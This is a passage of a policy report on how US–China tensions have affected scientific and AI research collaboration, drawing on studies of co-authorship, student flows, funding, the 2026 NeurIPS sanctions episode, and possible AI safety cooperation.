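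The loss per affected researcher was similar in both countries. But about 146,000 researchers in China worked with Americans in 2018, while 99,000 Americans worked with researchers in China, so China probably lost more in total. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China might accept a smaller loss of its own, but patients waiting for a treatment lose from the decline in both countries.

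### People who leave, stay away or change topic

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used online CVs to follow 129,223 doctoral students in science and engineering. After 2016, students with Chinese names became 15 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, compared with other students. The fall was larger among those from the best universities. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

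Flynn and colleagues estimate a loss of roughly 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. This number is uncertain because they inferred ethnicity from names and relied on posted CVs, and people who post their CVs tend to publish more than others. Many of these students went to other English-speaking countries, so improvements in China's own universities can't fully explain the loss.

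The decline began two years before the China Initiative, included people with no professional ties to China, and was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students and researchers were responding to perceived hostility more than to formal rules. If they are right, the way politicians talk about a narrow rule could do more damage than the rule itself, and repealing the rule would not bring everyone back.

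*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to AI. The study matched 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. After tensions rose, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second. At the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second. Departures from publishing were concentrated in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and physics.

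Many of the scientists with Chinese ties changed topics. Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2021 and cleared a year later, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists in less sensitive fields who switched topics lost less funding than those who didn't, but switching did not reduce the losses in the most affected fields, which included digital hardware.

Grant records list only awards, so the funding gap could mean that agencies rejected more applications or that scientists sent fewer. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, suggests that fewer applications explain at least part of the gap. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say so. Of those who wanted to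 avoid applying, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures.

In the same survey, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, between December 2021 and March 2022. It had no comparison group or random sample, and they warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm. The answer about forms is still useful to officials because a disclosure rule meant to reveal foreign ties can lead an honest scientist to give up the grant instead.

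Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published version of this research, reports that 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent moved abroad from the United States in 2021, up from 900 in 2010. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures were already increasing before 2018, partly because China offered more money and prestige, but they grew faster afterwards. In one well-known case, the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, and went on to lead Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

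### Do these findings apply to AI and to investment rules?

| Study | Main event studied | Fields | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | NIH investigations | Life sciences | 2021 |
| Aghion and colleagues | China Initiative and NIH investigations | Natural sciences, medicine and engineering | 2021 |
| Flynn and colleagues | US–China tension from 2016 | Science and engineering | 2019 |
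| Li and colleagues | US–China tension, including the China Initiative | Science and engineering | 2023 |
| Xie and colleagues' survey | China Initiative | Several, including computer science | 2022 |

All of these data predate the US outbound investment rule, and AI research differs from most of the work they cover. Losing a co-author may do less damage in AI than in biology, where it may also mean losing samples or access to a laboratory. AI researchers can keep working together by sharing code online, and new methods often spread through free preprints within days. But AI is more politically sensitive today than most medical research was in 2018, so researchers may be more cautious.

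The numbers are more relevant to research security schemes, under which a scientist can also lose a grant, than to investment rules, which don't cover joint papers. An investment rule could still add to the hostility that Flynn and colleagues consider important, but no study has measured whether it does.

An investment rule would probably harm open research more directly by restricting company laboratories. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and Amazon's in Shanghai both published their research, and the Treasury's proposal could prevent American companies from opening similar ones in China. Open research would lose whatever those laboratories would have published, unless the same people did the work elsewhere.

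### Joint AI papers since 2019

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). She sees two separate clusters forming, one around each country. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that collaboration across critical technologies also peaked in 2019, though the United States is still China's largest research partner.

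The share of papers that are joint can fall even when their number doesn't. Suppose researchers in China wrote 1,000 AI papers in one year, 100 of them with Americans, and 2,000 papers five years later, again with 100 joint ones. The joint share would have halved, though the number of joint papers stayed the same. China's output has grown this fast in some venues. Its researchers led 40 percent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, published in 2025, double the number in 2020.

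WIRED magazine found authors from both countries on about 3 percent of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024 and again in 2025, which suggests that joint work has become uncommon but hasn't collapsed. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he sees very few such collaborations, if any, and that people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. Another American professor said his department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. This fits the fall in doctoral students that Flynn and colleagues measured, though one department is weak evidence.

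### The four-day ban at NeurIPS

On March 23, 2026, the San Diego foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers many kinds of restriction. Taken literally, the rule excluded companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, and anyone who wrote papers with them.

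The organizers apologized on March 27. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that they blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and admitted that the link covered more restrictions than they had to follow. They replaced the link with one to a narrower list, which they said was aimed at groups such as terrorists and drug traffickers. By April, NeurIPS's online handbook (2026) had only one line on eligibility, which referred to State Department guidelines.

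The Chinese response outlasted the ban. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The association stopped paying for scientists to attend and, even after the apology, refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing researchers. One Chinese scientist said many of his colleagues had decided not to submit anything, because they feared for their careers at home.

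The conference also lost reviewers over the ban. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a sanctioned institution, refused to referee papers in protest, although she welcomed the later clarification. A mistake by a conference's lawyers can thus reduce scientific exchange even when the government has asked for nothing new. In 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office dropped a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

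Such mistakes are likely to recur because organizers face penalties if they break sanctions law but none if they exclude too many people. The mistakes also do more harm than they used to. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. American researchers would see much less of the field's work at a conference that excluded Chinese companies and their co-authors.

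### Do results still cross the border?

Flynn and colleagues also compared the shares of references to American and British work in papers by teams in China. After 2016, the American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British one, or about 6.5 percent of its usual level. The fall was more than twice as large for recent papers among the most cited in their field. Relative to British teams, American teams did not change how often they cited Chinese papers.

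The American papers were still available, so lost access cannot explain the fall in citations. Flynn and colleagues argue that a change in citation habits alone would have reduced citations of all American work equally. Citations of new and important papers fell more sharply, which suggests to them that researchers in China were hearing less about the latest work. But researchers in China who had relied on American papers published about as much as before, so they apparently found enough to build on.

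This pattern may also explain some of the fall in citations that Jia and colleagues found. American scientists with Chinese partners probably have more readers in China than those without. If those readers cite American work less, the scientists lose citations even when their research is as good as before.

More encouragingly, American and Chinese researchers use each other's open AI models. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many models that anyone can download, and Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania credits their innovations with changing practices across the industry. WIRED counted more than 60 NeurIPS papers in 2025 with American authors that used Alibaba's Qwen models, and more than 100 with Chinese authors that used Meta's Llama. A study by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in downloads of new open models by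 late 2025.

American controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing, and may have encouraged some of them. A company that foreign customers distrust can win users by giving its model away. But this openness depends on business decisions that can change, and Alibaba already keeps its largest "Max" models closed. China's draft export controls would leave room for open-source releases. An open model replaces only part of what a co-author provides, because it comes without the experience that partners gain by working together.

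### Joint work on AI safety

China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook the United Kingdom, according to Bucknall and colleagues. These collaborations are few, because most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Governments have also cooperated. In 2024, experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international report on AI safety.

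Safety research can be worth sharing with a rival because an accident may harm people outside the country that caused it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely, and the designs revealed little about the weapons themselves. Bucknall and colleagues look for AI research that would also reduce the risk of accidents while revealing little about sensitive technology.

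| Area | What rivals might share | Why it is easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Easier, because checking a claim does not usually improve the model |
| Protocols | Safety procedures and a common definition of an AI incident | Easier, because the partners mostly write down what both already know |
| Infrastructure | Computing clusters and research software | Harder, because a partner could use them to build more capable or harmful systems |
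| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Harder, because tests for dangerous abilities can reveal secrets |

The "easier" areas also carry risks. Inspectors who verify the computing in a data centre might learn how its security works. A country that helps write the software for these checks could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Countries can also use negotiations over common standards to favour their own companies.

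Parts of the "harder" areas look safe enough to share. To test whether a model can help attack a power grid, evaluators may need to know the grid's weaknesses. They may also use special techniques to get the model's best performance, and a rival could apply these to its own systems. Tests for false or biased answers raise neither problem. Sharing a general testing program also gives away much less than sharing a computing cluster.

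Bucknall and colleagues argue about the risks of cooperation and did not try to measure its benefits in each area. Some safety work, such as training a model on human feedback, can also make models more capable. Even so, the distinction is more helpful than listing "AI" as a sensitive technology, which puts a project on verifying computing use in the same category as one on target tracking.

### Were some of the lost collaborations dangerous?

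The studies of scientific output count every lost paper as a cost, but some of those papers may have helped the Chinese military. ASPI treats the decline since 2019 as a sign that policies to protect research from exploitation are having an effect. On this view, the policies were partly intended to reduce the number of joint papers.

Documented cases behind this concern include the Microsoft papers with China's National University of Defense Technology and the Stanford professor's work with a centre on the Entity List. The largest count comes from the House select committee on China. In September 2025 it identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners, the Associated Press reported. More than half involved organizations linked to China's defence research and industry. In one project, researchers from Arizona State University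 and the University of Texas worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University on decision-making under uncertainty, which the committee considered useful for electronic warfare.

Such counts are easy to misread. Scientists often thank every funder that supported any of the authors, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the Pentagon paid for the joint part. The committee linked the papers to more than $2.5 billion in funding, but a paper may account for only a small part of a large grant. A university's defence ties are also weak evidence about a particular department. And the papers were public, so Chinese engineers could have read them without taking part in the research.

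That last objection is weaker than it looks, because research partners learn things from each other that they don't publish. Supporters of open research can't easily argue both that losing a co-author does lasting damage and that a military laboratory gains nothing from having one.

Critics of the investigations note that they found few spies. H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was little or no evidence of trade secrets passing to China. Xie and colleagues report that the China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties rather than espionage. Undisclosed foreign funding is a problem for a grant agency, but it doesn't show that the research was dangerous.

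The small number of espionage cases doesn't settle the matter either, because most joint research with a military-linked university is legal, and prosecutors would have nothing to charge even if it improved a weapon. Sorting the lost collaborations by partner would be a better test. If joint papers with Chinese defence universities fell sharply while those with ordinary universities and hospitals held steady, the controls would have worked roughly as intended.

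The existing results suggest that the effect was much less selective. Jia and colleagues found losses across most kinds of institution and career stage in the life sciences, where few projects have an obvious military use. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. American policy is not responsible for the whole decline. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, points out that China's own political controls and data rules also discourage foreign scientists.

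*U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* says that military uses and talent recruitment programmes call for vigilance, but it recommends targeted protection over broad barriers. The House committee's figures can also support that position. By the committee's count, close to half of the Pentagon-funded papers involved no organization linked to China's defence sector, and a ban on all such work with China would stop those projects too.
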